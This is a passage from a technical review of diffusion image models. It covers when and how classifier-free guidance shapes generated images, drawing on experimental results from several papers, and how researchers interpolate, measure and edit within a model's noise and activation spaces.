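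Autoguidance is harder to explain by boundaries between classes, because both of its models are conditioned on the same class and it still improves images more than classifier-free guidance does. For the same reason, it can't replace the contrastive account of why guided images follow the prompt more closely. Karras and colleagues saw both methods improve quality in DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model, but classifier-free guidance also simplified the style and layout, while autoguidance preserved more of both.

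That observation doesn't fit easily with the closed-form result. If, as Pfrommer and colleagues say, their model covers autoguidance, then autoguidance should also concentrate samples around the image from zero noise. Variety may have survived because a weak version of the same model still distinguishes several kinds of image, whereas their theory models the guide as a single normal distribution. Repeating the test of animals facing left and right with autoguidance would help settle this, because both theories predict how the shares should change.

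## When does guidance act, and can its share be measured?

In the model with two possible images, the push from guidance faded once the noisy state clearly belonged to the requested image, because the estimates with and without the prompt, D_c and D_u, then agreed. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Detour Flow*, prove a general version for models that generate a requested class. If P(c|x) is the probability of the requested class c given the noisy state x, then

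‖D_c − D_u‖ ≤ (1 − P(c|x)) · M

where M is the largest distance between the estimate for class c and the estimate for any other class. With exact estimates, then, guidance can push hard only while the class is uncertain. In a trained network the difference never quite disappears, because the two estimates have different errors.

### Guiding only part of the path

The bound suggests that guidance determines the image's class early in the denoising path. Researchers test this by applying guidance during only part of the path and comparing the finished images.

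Dao and colleagues applied guidance in different parts of the denoising path of an unusual model. At high noise, the signal under the noise consists of features from DINOv2, a vision network that learned from unlabelled images. Pixels gradually replace those features as the noise falls. For each placement of guidance, the researchers generated one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the same starting noises and a guidance scale of w = 3. A separate classifier checked whether each image showed the right class.

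| Part of the path with guidance | Right class | Unguided failures corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | |
| First 5% | 75.6% | 60% |
| Next 5% | 60.8% | 33% |
| Last 90% | 59.6% | 32% |
| First 10% | 78.4% | 65% |
| All | 85.3% | 76% |

The first 5 percent of the path had a larger effect than the last 90 percent. The difference between the two feature estimates also shrank quickly, from 0.95 times the size of the conditional estimate at 2 percent of the path to 0.30 times at 6.8 percent.

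Early guidance also made about 20 images wrong that were right without it. Without early guidance, 557 images showed the wrong class. Correcting 60 percent of them should have raised the accuracy to about 77.7 percent, but it reached only 75.6 percent.

These percentages refer to time, which runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. A sampler can spread its steps unevenly over that time, and the sampler Dao and colleagues recommend puts nearly half of its 100 steps in the first 5 percent. Their model may also settle the class unusually early, because DINOv2 features separate classes much better than pixels do.

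Cai, Su and Wang (2026), in *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance*, ran a similar test on DiT-XL/2, a more conventional diffusion transformer. They used w = 2 and 20 steps, and generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures for each setting. With guidance throughout, the FID was 6.24. Stopping guidance after step 6 raised it to 8.45, but stopping after step 12 or 16 barely changed it (6.24 and 6.23).

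After the stop, Cai and colleagues dropped the class label as well as the extra push, so the model finished each picture with its unconditional estimate. The label itself therefore made almost no difference to the FID score after step 12. But FID compares whole sets of images, so individual pictures may still have changed.

### The same amount of guidance, early or late

The windows in these tests differ in length, so it is hard to separate the effect of guidance's timing from the effect of its amount. *Geometric Decomposition of Generative Feature Shift with an Application to Classifier-Free Guidance* (Yi and Wang, 2026) compares early and late guidance over the same number of steps. The test used SDXL with 40 prompts that each named two objects, such as a person and a snowboard, and 32 seeds per prompt, for 1,280 images per schedule.

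Each image took 32 deterministic steps. The first ten used an empty prompt, so all five schedules continued from the same noisy state. From step 11 onwards, every schedule used the real prompt. One added no further guidance. The other four raised w to 16 for steps 11–15, 22–26, 16–26 or 11–26, and kept it at 1 elsewhere. By the sampler's formula, the noise level falls from about 5.4 to 2.8 during steps 11–15, and from about 1.0 to 0.28 during steps 22–26.

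An object detector then measured what share of the requested objects appeared in the finished images. Yi and Wang repeated the experiment on a 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 Klein.

| Steps with w = 16 | SDXL | FLUX.2 Klein |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 11.9% |
| 22–26 (late) | 43.9% | 25.2% |
| 11–15 (early) | 68.2% | 65.7% |
| 11–26 (full) | 73.9% | 67.5% |

In SDXL, early guidance beat late guidance for all 40 prompts. Extra steps could not make up for starting late. In FLUX.2 Klein, guidance during steps 16–26 reached only 44.6 percent, even though it covered eleven steps and the early schedule covered only five.

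Early guidance took effect quickly. After four guided steps in SDXL, the detector found half of the requested objects in the denoised estimates. With the prompt but no extra guidance, it found 1.3 percent of them.

A guidance scale of 16 is very strong, and people don't normally withhold the prompt for the first ten steps. "Early" here means soon after the prompt was first applied. The experiment doesn't test guidance during the first ten steps, when the noise was highest and much of the layout may have been taking shape.

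### The right class or a varied set

Measuring by FID can lead to a different conclusion about when guidance helps. In *Guidance as Variance Matching*, Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) applied guidance at w = 2 in one band of noise levels at a time. They used EDM2-XS, a small model that generates 64-pixel ImageNet images. Guidance made FID worse above a noise level of about 5 and improved it by 4 to 10 percent below about 3.

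They also compared D_c − D_u with the model's own error, using a much larger model's estimates in place of the correct ones. At high noise, the squared difference was fifteen times the model's squared error, and almost all of it was information about the label. At lower noise, where guidance helped, the squared difference was smaller than the squared error. This supports the view that guidance improves quality partly by using the difference between a better and a worse estimate.

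Early guidance can correct an image's class and still make FID worse. It pushes every image towards the average for its class, which makes the class easier to recognise but raises FID by reducing variety. Dao and colleagues got their best FID with a sampler that leaves classifier-free guidance off for the first 5 percent of the path, even though guidance had corrected the most failures there.

Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already found in 2024 that limiting guidance to a middle range of noise levels improved both image quality and variety. Newer methods choose the scale for each step automatically. Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, learn a separate w for every step by balancing two aims: the images should match the prompt, and their distribution should stay close to the original data. They compared their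 schedule with older ones on EDM2-S, generating 50,000 images for each:

| Guidance schedule | FID | Right class |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, w = 1.4 | 2.29 | 88.5% |
| Middle range only, w = 2.1 | 1.68 | 89.4% |
| Learned | 1.70 | 89.9% |

The middle range, from a noise level of about 2.9 down to 0.28, gave the lowest FID of the three schedules. The learned schedule's FID was within 0.02 of that, and its accuracy was half a point higher. On DiT-XL/2, the learned schedule averaged an FID of 5.30 over three sets of 10,000 images, compared with 5.33 for the middle range.

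The learned schedules change shape with the balance between the two aims, and they don't simply reproduce the middle range. Schedules with different shapes can therefore score almost equally well, so an average score doesn't reliably show when guidance affected a particular image. Backour and colleagues derive another schedule from the variance of the model's estimates, and it has no settings to tune. Raters preferred the images it produced with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to those from hand-made schedules.

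Chen and colleagues also show how early guidance can go wrong in a single picture, generated from the prompt "a photo of four cups". With constant guidance at w = 9, a vague dark patch began to turn into a fifth cup early in denoising, and the later steps kept it. With a learned schedule that guided more weakly at the start, the patch stayed vague and later disappeared, leaving four cups.

The example is good evidence that strong early guidance created the extra cup, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The learned schedule can also differ from the constant one at later steps, and a change there might have helped remove the patch. The intermediate pictures show the guided estimate, which includes the push from guidance, so an early cup-like shape may not yet be present in the noisy state. A cleaner test would lower w only in the early steps and keep it at 9 afterwards.

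### Adding up the pushes

An obvious way to measure guidance's share in one image is to record the extra push at every step and add them up. In a deterministic step from σ to σ′, the part of the movement that comes from setting w above 1 is

(1 − σ′/σ)(w − 1)(D_c − D_u)

In the two-image model, the run that starts on the wrong side begins at x = −2 and σ = 2, with a prompt for +1 and w = 3. The state moves from −2 to +1, a distance of 3. With very small steps, the extra pushes from guidance add up to about 1.71, so by this count guidance accounts for about 57 percent of the distance.

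But the same run at w = 1 also finishes at +1, because the conditional estimate alone pulls the state all the way there. Guidance brings the state close to +1 sooner, which leaves less distance for the conditional estimate to cover. Because the two contributions depend on each other, we can't subtract one and hold the other fixed.

The sum can also be far too small. In an unprompted run that has reached x = −0.1 at σ = 1, one push of 0.2 moves the state to 0.1. The deterministic sampler never crosses zero by itself, so the push changes the final image from −1 to +1, a difference of 2.

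Both errors occur because a push changes the noisy state, and the network computes every later estimate from that changed state. For guidance by an outside score, *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (Barthakur, Niepert and Chamon, 2026) calculates how a small change in the scale at one step affects the total score along the path. The result is the effect at the next step plus the sum of the effects at all the steps after that. Each of those later effects depends on how sensitive the intervening steps are to a change in their input.

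Those sensitivities depend on the later guidance scales, so the effect of a push at step 3 depends partly on how strong guidance is at step 12. Accounting for this dependence requires second derivatives of the network. Barthakur and colleagues ignore it when they train a schedule, which cuts the compute for each calculation to about a quarter.

Chen and colleagues face the same problem when they learn a schedule. They first calculate how to change each scale, assuming the recorded paths stay the same. Because changing the scales also changes the paths, they limit the change and then run the sampler again to see what the new schedule does.

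The effects of guiding separate parts of the path don't sum to the effect of guiding all of it either. In Dao and colleagues' experiment, guiding only the first 5 percent of the path corrected 60 percent of the failures, guiding only the next 5 percent corrected 33 percent, and guiding only the last 90 percent corrected 32 percent. These add up to 125 percent, yet guidance throughout corrected only 76 percent. Many images must have been correctable in more than one part. In Yi and Wang's SDXL test, early guidance raised detection by 49.7 percentage points and late guidance by 25.4, a total of 75.1. The full schedule raised it by only 55.4, even though it also guided the six steps in between.

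This overlap would occur even if the pushes added perfectly, because an image either shows the right class or doesn't. Once an early push has corrected the class, a later one can't correct it again.

One exact sum does exist, but it measures something else. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* gives a formula for how guidance changes the probability density of a finished image x under a deterministic sampler. Let x_σ be the guided path that ends at x, and let L = log p(x_σ|c) − log p(x_σ) measure how strongly the noisy state favours the prompt. With Δ for the sum of second derivatives, and σ as the noise level, the formula becomes

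log p_w(x) = log p(x|c) − ∫ σ(w − 1)[ΔL + ∇L · ∇ log p(x_σ|c)] dσ + constant

The scale w can vary with σ, and each noise level contributes a definite amount to the integral. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example with variances 1 and 2, the integral reproduces the guided images' variance of 2^(1−w).

The contributions still can't serve as fixed shares. The path x_σ is itself guided, so changing w at one noise level changes the contributions at others. The formula also concerns the probability of the whole image, so it could show that guidance made a picture much more likely without showing whether guidance contributed to the dog being on the left.

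### Running it again without guidance

The summed push measures how far the guidance term moved the noisy state along the path the sampler took. Finding out what the picture would have been with a different guidance scale requires a counterfactual rerun, which changes only that scale and keeps the starting noise, prompt and step settings. If the sampler is stochastic, the rerun must also reuse the later random draws.

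If the dog is on the left with guidance and on the right without it, guidance changed its position for that starting noise. If the dog is on the left both times, guidance wasn't needed to put it there, although it may have moved it there sooner. In either case, we can't assign guidance a percentage of the credit, because the starting noise and the prompt were also needed.

"Without guidance" can mean setting w = 1, which removes the extra push but keeps the prompt, or w = 0, which removes the prompt as well. From x = −2 at σ = 2, the rerun with w = 1 finishes at +1 and the rerun with w = 0 finishes at −1. The prompt therefore changed the finished image, but the extra push did not. Cai and colleagues removed both partway through, while Yi and Wang kept the prompt and varied only the strength of the extra push.

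A rerun can also test guidance over just part of the path. One can save the noisy states, switch to w = 1 at a chosen step, and see whether the dog still ends up on the left. Turning guidance off only before that step is a different test, because the later guided steps then start from a different state. If the dog moves in neither rerun, the early and late guidance may each have been enough alone, or guidance may not have mattered at all. A full rerun at w = 1 would help tell these apart.

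### When guidance is part of the network

All of this assumes that the sampler computes D_c and D_u separately. FLUX.1 [dev] doesn't work that way, because its developers trained it with guidance distillation. In this kind of training, one network learns to produce in a single evaluation what another produces with two. A typical objective makes the average of

‖D(x, σ, c, w) − [D_u + w(D_c − D_u)]‖²

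as small as possible. The bracket is the original model's guided estimate, and D(x, σ, c, w) is the new network's imitation of it. The guidance scale becomes an input to the network, like the noise level. When someone sets guidance to 3.5 in FLUX.1 [dev], the network receives that number, and the sampler never calculates a separate push that could be recorded or added up.

A user can still rerun the model with a different guidance scale and everything else fixed. They could also evaluate the network at scales of 3 and 4 from the same noisy state. If the network imitated the original model exactly, the output at 4 minus the output at 3 would equal the original model's D_c − D_u. Checking whether the step from 4 to 5 gives the same difference would partially test that assumption. A scale of 1 should give the unguided estimate, but the output may be unreliable if training didn't include such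 low scales.

Guidance may be easier to separate after some forms of distillation than after others. *Efficient Distillation of Classifier-Free Guidance using Adapters* (2025) trains adapters, small additions to an existing network, to imitate guidance. If the original weights stay fixed, removing the adapters restores the unguided network, which can be rerun to compare its output with the guided version.

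In FLUX.1 [dev], changing the guidance setting shows only how the distilled network responds to that input. If the dog stays on the left at every setting, guidance could still be the reason, because distillation may have trained the network to place it there regardless of the setting.

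## What are a diffusion model's latent spaces, and what does moving through them change?

To find out what would have put the dog on the right, we can change the prompt or the guidance scale, or we can directly change the numbers inside the generation process. Papers often call the second approach moving through the model's latent space, but they use "latent space" to mean three different things.

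### Three spaces with one name

"Latent space" can mean the space of noisy states, which contains every array x the sampler could pass through between the starting noise and the finished image. It can also mean the space of an autoencoder's compressed latents, or the network's internal activations at a single step. Researchers often use the activations at a U-Net's narrowest layer, the bottleneck, and call them h-space.

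Noisy states and compressed latents are easy to confuse because they have the same shape. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses an array of 64 by 64 positions with 4 numbers at each, 16,384 in all. This array is a noisy state during denoising and a compressed latent once the noise is gone. The bottleneck activations are a separate array, which the network computes anew at every step.

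Neither noisy states nor compressed latents are neatly arranged by meaning. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, point out that autoencoders are designed for perceptual compression, so simple mixtures of compressed latents don't give coherent in-between images. Mixing the latents of two images, one with a dog on the left and one with a dog on the right, usually gives something like a double exposure. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, note that moving the starting noise along a direction tends to change the image in strange ways, and they look to h-space for better directions.

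### The sampler's path and a researcher's move

"Traversal" also has two meanings. It can mean the denoising path the sampler follows while producing one image, or a deliberate move by a researcher, who shifts a state to a different point at the same noise level and lets the sampler finish from there. The deliberate move leads to a different image, which the researcher can compare with the original.

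Neither kind of traversal necessarily follows the data manifold, the thin, curved region where realistic images are assumed to lie. The sampler's path can't follow it, because every state before the last contains noise. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d numbers has a length close to σ√d, so a noisy state lies about that far from the clean image. With 16,384 numbers, the distance is about 13 at σ = 0.1 and about 128 at σ = 1, which is roughly the length of a clean Stable Diffusion latent.

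The sampler therefore approaches the manifold from outside and reaches it only at the end. Saito and Matsubara cite Jan Stanczuk and colleagues, who found that at low noise the score points almost perpendicularly towards the manifold. The denoised estimates don't follow the manifold either, because the early ones are blurred averages rather than realistic photographs.

### Mixing two starting noises

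The simplest deliberate move is to mix two starting noises, a and b, in a straight line:

(1 − u)a + ub

with u running from 0 to 1. If a puts the dog on the left and b puts it on the right, one might hope that u = 0.5 would put it in the middle. It usually gives a blurry picture instead, because the mixture is too short.

If the starting noise is scaled so that each of its 16,384 numbers has standard deviation 1, its squared length is the sum of 16,384 squares that average about 1, so its length is close to √16,384 = 128. This length varies little between noise samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Two independent samples are nearly perpendicular, typically to within about half a degree. By Pythagoras, a straight-line mixture of the two, with weights 1 − u and u, therefore has a length of about 128 · √((1 − u)² + u²).

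| Share of the second noise, u | Length on the straight line | Length on the spherical path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 128 |
| 0.25 | 101 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 128 |
| 1 | 128 | 128 |

The midpoint is more than 50 standard deviations shorter than ordinary noise, so the network was effectively never trained on anything like it at that noise level. In the Gaussian model that Wang and Vastola solved, each feature's final value is proportional to its part of the starting noise, so the midpoint would bring every feature about 29 percent closer to the average image, removing contrast and detail.

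Spherical interpolation avoids this by following an arc. If θ is the angle between the two noises, the mixture is

[sin((1 − u)θ)/sin θ] a + [sin(uθ)/sin θ] b

For perpendicular noises, the midpoint is (a + b)/√2, and its length is 128 again. Every point on the arc is a plausible starting noise for the network.

A plausible noise still needn't give an in-between picture. Any continuous path from a noise that puts the dog on the left to one that puts it on the right has to cross a boundary, where the image can change abruptly. In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) followed spherical paths between pairs of noises and measured how far the finished latent moved at each small step, using the same pairs with ordinary prompts and with prompts that led to malformed images. In the malformed cases, the finished latents followed more winding paths and made larger sudden jumps.

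A jump isn't always the model's mistake. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) used diffusion models that generate joint angles for a robot arm, so that the arm's hand reaches a requested place. The researchers could check every result exactly. Along a straight line between two noisy states, the generated angles stayed close to valid but switched sharply between two separate groups of solutions. No continuous series of valid angles joined the groups, so the model had to jump. (An arm has only six or seven joints, and in so few dimensions the shortened midpoint is still a fairly ordinary noise.)

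### Measuring a step by its effect

The ordinary distance between two noises is a poor predictor of how different their images will be. A pullback metric instead measures a small step in one space by how much change it causes in another.

Suppose the starting noise is two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The dog's position is 3z₁, and the brightness of the sand is 0.1z₂. A step of 0.1 in z₁ changes the output by 0.3, while the same step in z₂ changes it by 0.01. The step in z₁ is therefore 30 times as long under the pullback metric.

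In general, let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. A small step v changes the output by about Jv, so its squared length under the pullback metric is

‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv

For a neural network, J differs from point to point, so the length of a longer path is the sum of the lengths of many tiny steps along it. The shortest path between two points, a geodesic, may look curved in the original space.

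The shortest path through the noise depends on how one measures differences between the generated images, and pixel distance is a poor choice. In *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) proved that with this measure and a deterministic sampler, the shortest paths always produce straight-line blends of pixels. The pulled-back length of a path through the noise is the length of the path its images follow through pixel space. The shortest path there is a straight line, and since the sampler is invertible, some path through the noise produces it. The shortest path from a dog on the left to a dog on the right is therefore a cross-fade, with one dog fading out as the other fades in.

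A stochastic sampler poses a different problem because it adds so much random noise later that the final image is almost independent of the starting noise, and the distance between any two starting noises becomes practically zero. Karczewski and colleagues instead treat a noisy state and its noise level as one point, and measure how much the distribution of possible clean images changes between points. The shortest path between two images then adds just enough noise to erase what is specific to the first, and removes noise to bring in what is specific to the second.

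This also lets us compare the two kinds of traversal. In a large ImageNet model, the sampler's paths looked almost the same as the shortest paths between their endpoints. But the new distance doesn't match how different images look to people. On 200 pairs of ImageNet pictures, its correlation with LPIPS, a standard measure of perceptual difference, was about −0.07.

The geometry also depends on how distance is measured. *ELROND* (2026) compared a diffusion model with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Equal steps in the diffusion model's text input changed the pictures smoothly but followed a strongly curved path in CLIP, so distances in CLIP don't match those in the diffusion model. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) similarly found that in StyleGAN2, an older kind of image generator, the path between the same two images depended on whether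 the researchers measured distance using latent numbers, pixels or the features of a recognition network.

### Many noises, one meaning

*Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses a pullback metric to explain why some changes to the starting noise transform an image while others of the same size barely show. The paper splits the process into two maps. The first is the deterministic sampler, which turns noise into an image and discards no information because it is locally invertible. The second uses a network such as CLIP to summarise the image's content as a list of numbers. Many different images have the same content, so many different starting noises lead to the same content.

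Let J be the Jacobian of the two maps combined, where the starting noise consists of d numbers. Its rank k is the number of independent ways small changes to the noise can change the content. Yan and colleagues prove that, under the pullback metric, every step within a subspace of d − k dimensions has zero length, and every step perpendicular to it has positive length. A small step within this subspace leaves the content unchanged, apart from effects that shrink with the square of the step's size.

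That theorem is basic linear algebra. The important claim, that k is much smaller than d, is an assumption, and it holds automatically when the content is summarised in a short list of numbers. FLUX.1 [dev] starts a 1024-pixel image from 262,144 random numbers, while a common version of CLIP represents an image with 768. At least 99.7 percent of the dimensions therefore have no first-order effect on the CLIP representation, however the diffusion model maps noise to images. If the content is a single number, such as the dog's horizontal position, at most one dimension has a first-order effect on it.

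Different seeds can still give very different pictures because their noises are far apart. Only about 5.4 percent of a random step's length lies within a given 768-dimensional subspace of FLUX's noise. But two independent noises are about 724 apart, so they differ by about 39 within that subspace, which is enough to change the content considerably.

A second theorem gives how common each kind of content is as the sum of the noise density over all the noises that lead to it, with more weight where the content is less sensitive to the noise. If dogs on the left are common for some prompt, a large region of noise must lead to them.

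Yan and colleagues then tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. On Z-Image, they tried six random directions per prompt, for 211 prompts and six ways of summarising the content. The effective number of independent responses was about 5.4, out of a maximum of 6. This shows that the measurements behave similarly across summaries, but it can't show that k is small, because six directions can't reveal a rank above six. They warn against reading 5.4 as an estimate of the full rank.

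Finding the sensitive directions exactly requires differentiating through the whole sampler, which takes too much computation for routine use. As a proxy, Yan and colleagues subtract the network's prediction without the prompt from its prediction with the prompt, at a high noise level. Guidance amplifies this same difference. They assume that the difference points mainly towards noises whose content fits the prompt better, with an error of unknown size. They also remove the part that would change the noise's length.

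They tested the proxy by taking a small step along it and along each of 32 random directions, then generating an image from each new starting point. They used the changes in content to calculate the 10 or 16 most sensitive combinations of those directions, and measured how much of the proxy lay within them.

| Model | Share of proxy in top 10 | Share of proxy in top 16 | Change in content, relative to an average random step |
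|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 97.0% | 98.8% | 2.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 87.4% | 96.2% | 2.5 |
| Z-Image | 92.3% | 97.5% | 2.4 |

The shares are high partly because the proxy was one of the 33 directions used to calculate the combinations. On average, the top 16 combinations would contain nearly half of any direction in that set, and more of a direction with a stronger effect. If the researchers had used only the 32 random directions, the proxy would have had almost no overlap with the combinations, because random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular to any given direction.

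The last column is better evidence. In all three models, a step along the proxy changed the content more than any of the random steps did, but its effect was only 2 to 2.5 times that of the average random step. If the content depended equally on 768 directions and the proxy lay entirely within them, a very small step along the proxy in FLUX should have about 18 times the effect of a random step. The comparison is rough because the actual steps may have been too large for that calculation to hold, but it suggests either that the proxy lies mostly outside the sensitive directions or that random steps matter more than the geometric account implies.

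A step can also change an image's content without making it fit the prompt better. In 48 FLUX test cases, the proxy's effect on content ranked on average at the 99.5th percentile of random steps. Its effect on how well the image matched the prompt, counting improvements as positive and losses as negative, ranked only at the 53rd.

The proxy does help to choose a better starting noise. Yan and colleagues' method moves FLUX's noise a distance of 6 along the proxy, about 1 percent of the noise's length. Across 384 prompt-seed combinations, this raised the average score given by a human-preference model from 10.47 to 10.67. In a user study of text-to-image results, people chose the adjusted images 74 percent of the time, but only 55 percent for prompts about spatial relations or lettering. These results don't require the geometric account to be right, because a useful direction could exist even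 if many others mattered too.

For the dog on the beach, one could use the dog's horizontal position as the content and measure how it responds to small changes in the starting noise. That would show which parts of the noise shift the dog a few pixels to the right, but not necessarily how much the noise would have to change to put the dog on the other side of the picture.

### Paths that stay near realistic images

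Saito and Matsubara's metric measures a step by how much the score, (D − x)/σ², changes, and it doesn't need an outside network to summarise the content. A step v again has squared length ‖Jv‖², where J is now the Jacobian of the score.

The Gaussian model shows why this metric should favour realistic images. In a direction where the clean data have mean zero and variance λ, the score is −x/(λ + σ²), so a step of length 1 changes the score by 1/(λ + σ²). λ is large along the data manifold and close to zero in directions that leave it. If λ is 25 along the manifold and zero off it, and σ = 0.5, a step off the manifold counts as 101 times as long as a step along it. Shortest paths therefore tend to run parallel to the manifold. At σ = 5, the ratio falls to 2, because the noise almost hides the manifold's shape.

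To interpolate between two photographs, Saito and Matsubara run Stable Diffusion 2.1's deterministic sampler backwards on each one, stopping at an intermediate noise level of about σ = 2.3 on the model's standard schedule. They join the two noisy states with a spherical path and place nine points along it. Then they adjust those points 500 times to reduce the sum of squared changes in score from each point to the next. Finally, they use the sampler to denoise every point.

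They compared this method with several others on pairs of similar images. They also tried to reconstruct the middle of three consecutive video frames from the other two. The FID columns in the table compare the interpolated pictures with real ones. The last two columns give the mean squared error against the real middle frame, in thousandths. The density-based method favours paths through high-probability noisy states.

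| Path between the two states | FID, animal faces | FID, celebrity faces | Frame error, natural scenes | Frame error, people moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 119.6 | 95.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Spherical | 26.1 | 37.8 | 15.4 | 6.1 |
| Density-based | 25.8 | 36.0 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Score-based | 21.0 | 32.5 | 8.8 | 2.0 |

The video test is the more convincing of the two because it has a right answer. The straight line beat the spherical path on squared error in both video columns, probably because squared error can penalize blur only lightly. The spherical path did better than the straight line on LPIPS, which penalizes blur more. The score-based path came first on both measures. The density-based method tended to smooth away texture, such as ripples on water, which fits earlier findings that the most probable images often lack detail.

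Shortest paths under this metric are straight lines in the space of scores, so they don't reduce to the pixel cross-fades that Karczewski and colleagues described. However, the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, which are U-Nets, and Saito and Matsubara leave newer architectures to future work. The face tests also used only fairly similar pairs. It is unclear how well the method would handle a dog moving across a FLUX image.

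The same metric can identify the part of guidance that pushes an image away from the manifold. Saito and Matsubara weakened that part and generated 30,000 images at a guidance scale of w = 13.5 (12.5 in their notation). FID fell from 17.28 to 16.04, while the match between images and prompts stayed the same. At least some of the damage from strong guidance therefore seems to come from pushes that aren't needed to match the prompt.

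### Directions that edit an image

Unlike interpolation, which needs two endpoints, an editing direction is a single change, such as adding a smile, that one can apply to many images. Mingi Kwon, Jaeseok Jeong and Youngjung Uh found such directions in h-space in 2022, using CLIP to look for changes that matched a description.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains their procedure. The deterministic sampler runs backwards from a photograph to its starting noise and then denoises it again, this time with a change Δh added to the bottleneck activations. The change affects the denoised estimate but not the noise that the sampler keeps. If D̃ is the altered estimate, the step becomes

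x′ = D̃ + (σ′/σ)(x − D)

An ordinary step would use D̃ in both places, so the edit would move the next state by only (1 − σ′/σ)(D̃ − D). When a step removes 10 percent of the noise, nine tenths of the edit cancels out, whereas Kwon and colleagues' version keeps all of it. By this calculation, their procedure mostly makes the edit stronger. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) found the same in practice, where a larger change in an ordinary step gave very similar results with one network evaluation per step instead of two.

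*GeoNaviDiff* (2026) applies the edit only during the early, high-noise part of denoising. Ordinary denoising steps follow, and the last of these add fresh noise.

h-space is attractive partly because its structure seems fairly stable during denoising. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that the activations for different artists' styles formed separate clusters at every timestep tested. But the bottleneck doesn't hold all of the network's information about an image because, as Saito and Matsubara point out, a U-Net's shortcuts carry some of it around the bottleneck.

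Park and colleagues used a pullback metric to connect h-space with the noisy states x. They looked for the small change in x that most alters the bottleneck activations, then for the most effective change perpendicular to it, and so on. Pushing x along one of these directions at a single step was enough to edit the finished image. Pushes at the highest noise level changed coarse features such as age or species, while pushes 60 percent of the way through the noising schedule changed finer ones, such as facial expression.

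The directions for different images were most alike at the highest noise, where a direction from one image also worked on others. By the 60 percent point, directions no longer transferred well. The prompt also affected the directions. When Park and colleagues used the word "lion" to find directions in Stable Diffusion, all the leading ones produced lion-like features.

Moving along some directions changed more of the image than their labels suggest. One direction that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, which Park and colleagues attribute to the rarity of bearded women in the training data. In Stable Diffusion, moving along some directions changed the image abruptly. Park and colleagues leave open whether transformers have an activation space where ordinary distances work as well as they do in a U-Net's bottleneck.

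Directions can also go into the model through the prompt. Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, start from about 100 unlabelled pictures of, say, faces and learn up to 100 vectors that take the place of an encoded prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their training objective is contrastive. It rewards a vector for changing the network's prediction in a similar way on different pictures, and for doing so differently from the other vectors. If D_d is the denoised estimate with such a vector as the prompt, the edit adds

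λ(D_d − D_u)

to the guided estimate, where λ sets its strength. This has the same form as the push from classifier-free guidance, with a learned vector instead of words. Dalva and Yanardag looked at the results and gave the directions names such as "lipstick" afterwards.

In *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025) calculate directions from the weights of a self-attention layer, without using any images. They choose the directions that should change the layer's output most. They report better edits than four earlier methods, including Park and colleagues', but tested only seven directions on 15 face images.

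Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) ran a more thorough test in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*. Their method steers a model trained without class labels towards a class chosen later. At high noise, it pushes the state using the average of that class's images and the main ways they vary. At lower noise, it adds to the network's activations a direction learned by comparing lightly noised photographs of the class with photographs of other things. On CIFAR-10, 96.6 percent of the method's images showed the requested class, compared with 86.0 percent for guidance by a classifier trained on noisy images. The researchers also extended the method to a diffusion transformer.

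### Does an edit reveal a cause?

Suppose that adding some direction to the activations moves the dog to the right. This doesn't by itself show that the original run put the dog on the left because of its activations' value along that direction.

The original and edited runs use the same starting noise, prompt and settings, so the difference between the images must come from the edit. This proves that the network's later computations respond to the direction, which a correlation between the direction and the dog's position would not prove. The original run may well contain the relevant information too. Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations recorded while their CIFAR-10 model was generating images. Even at high noise, the classifiers could predict the class of the finished picture.

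Editing an activation can change an image even if that activation didn't produce the original result. Suppose two activations, a₁ and a₂, affect a dog's position, and the dog is on the left whenever a₁ + a₂ is positive and on the right otherwise. In the original run, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −0.5, so the dog is on the left. Lowering a₂ by 3 moves the dog to the right, so a₂ is a good editing direction. But in the original run, a₂ pushed the dog toward the right. Setting a₂ to zero would leave the dog on the left, while setting a₁ to zero would move it to the right.

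Wang and colleagues' other results show that this concern applies to real models. They added as much noise to photographs as the sampler's states contained and recorded the model's activations. At high noise, classifiers trained on these activations did little better than chance. This makes sense because heavy noise hides a photograph's class, while a deterministic sampler's noisy state already determines the outcome, as in the model with two possible images.

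The directions that steered the model came from photographs with much less noise, and they were poorly aligned with the corresponding directions at high noise. They work in the middle and late part of denoising, when the class of the original image may already be determined, so an edit can change an earlier outcome without using the mechanism that produced it. Similarly, Sakamoto and Sakamoto's late pushes turned other CIFAR-10 images into airplanes.

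A better test removes something the original run contained. A researcher would record the activations in the run that put the dog on the left, replace their component along the chosen direction with its average over other runs of the same prompt, and denoise again from the same starting noise. If the dog moves to the right, and equally large changes along random directions don't move it, the dog's position in the original run depended on that component. If the dog stays on the left, the component could still have contributed, because the U-Net's shortcuts may have carried the same information.

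## What do the network's internal activations reveal about the coming image?

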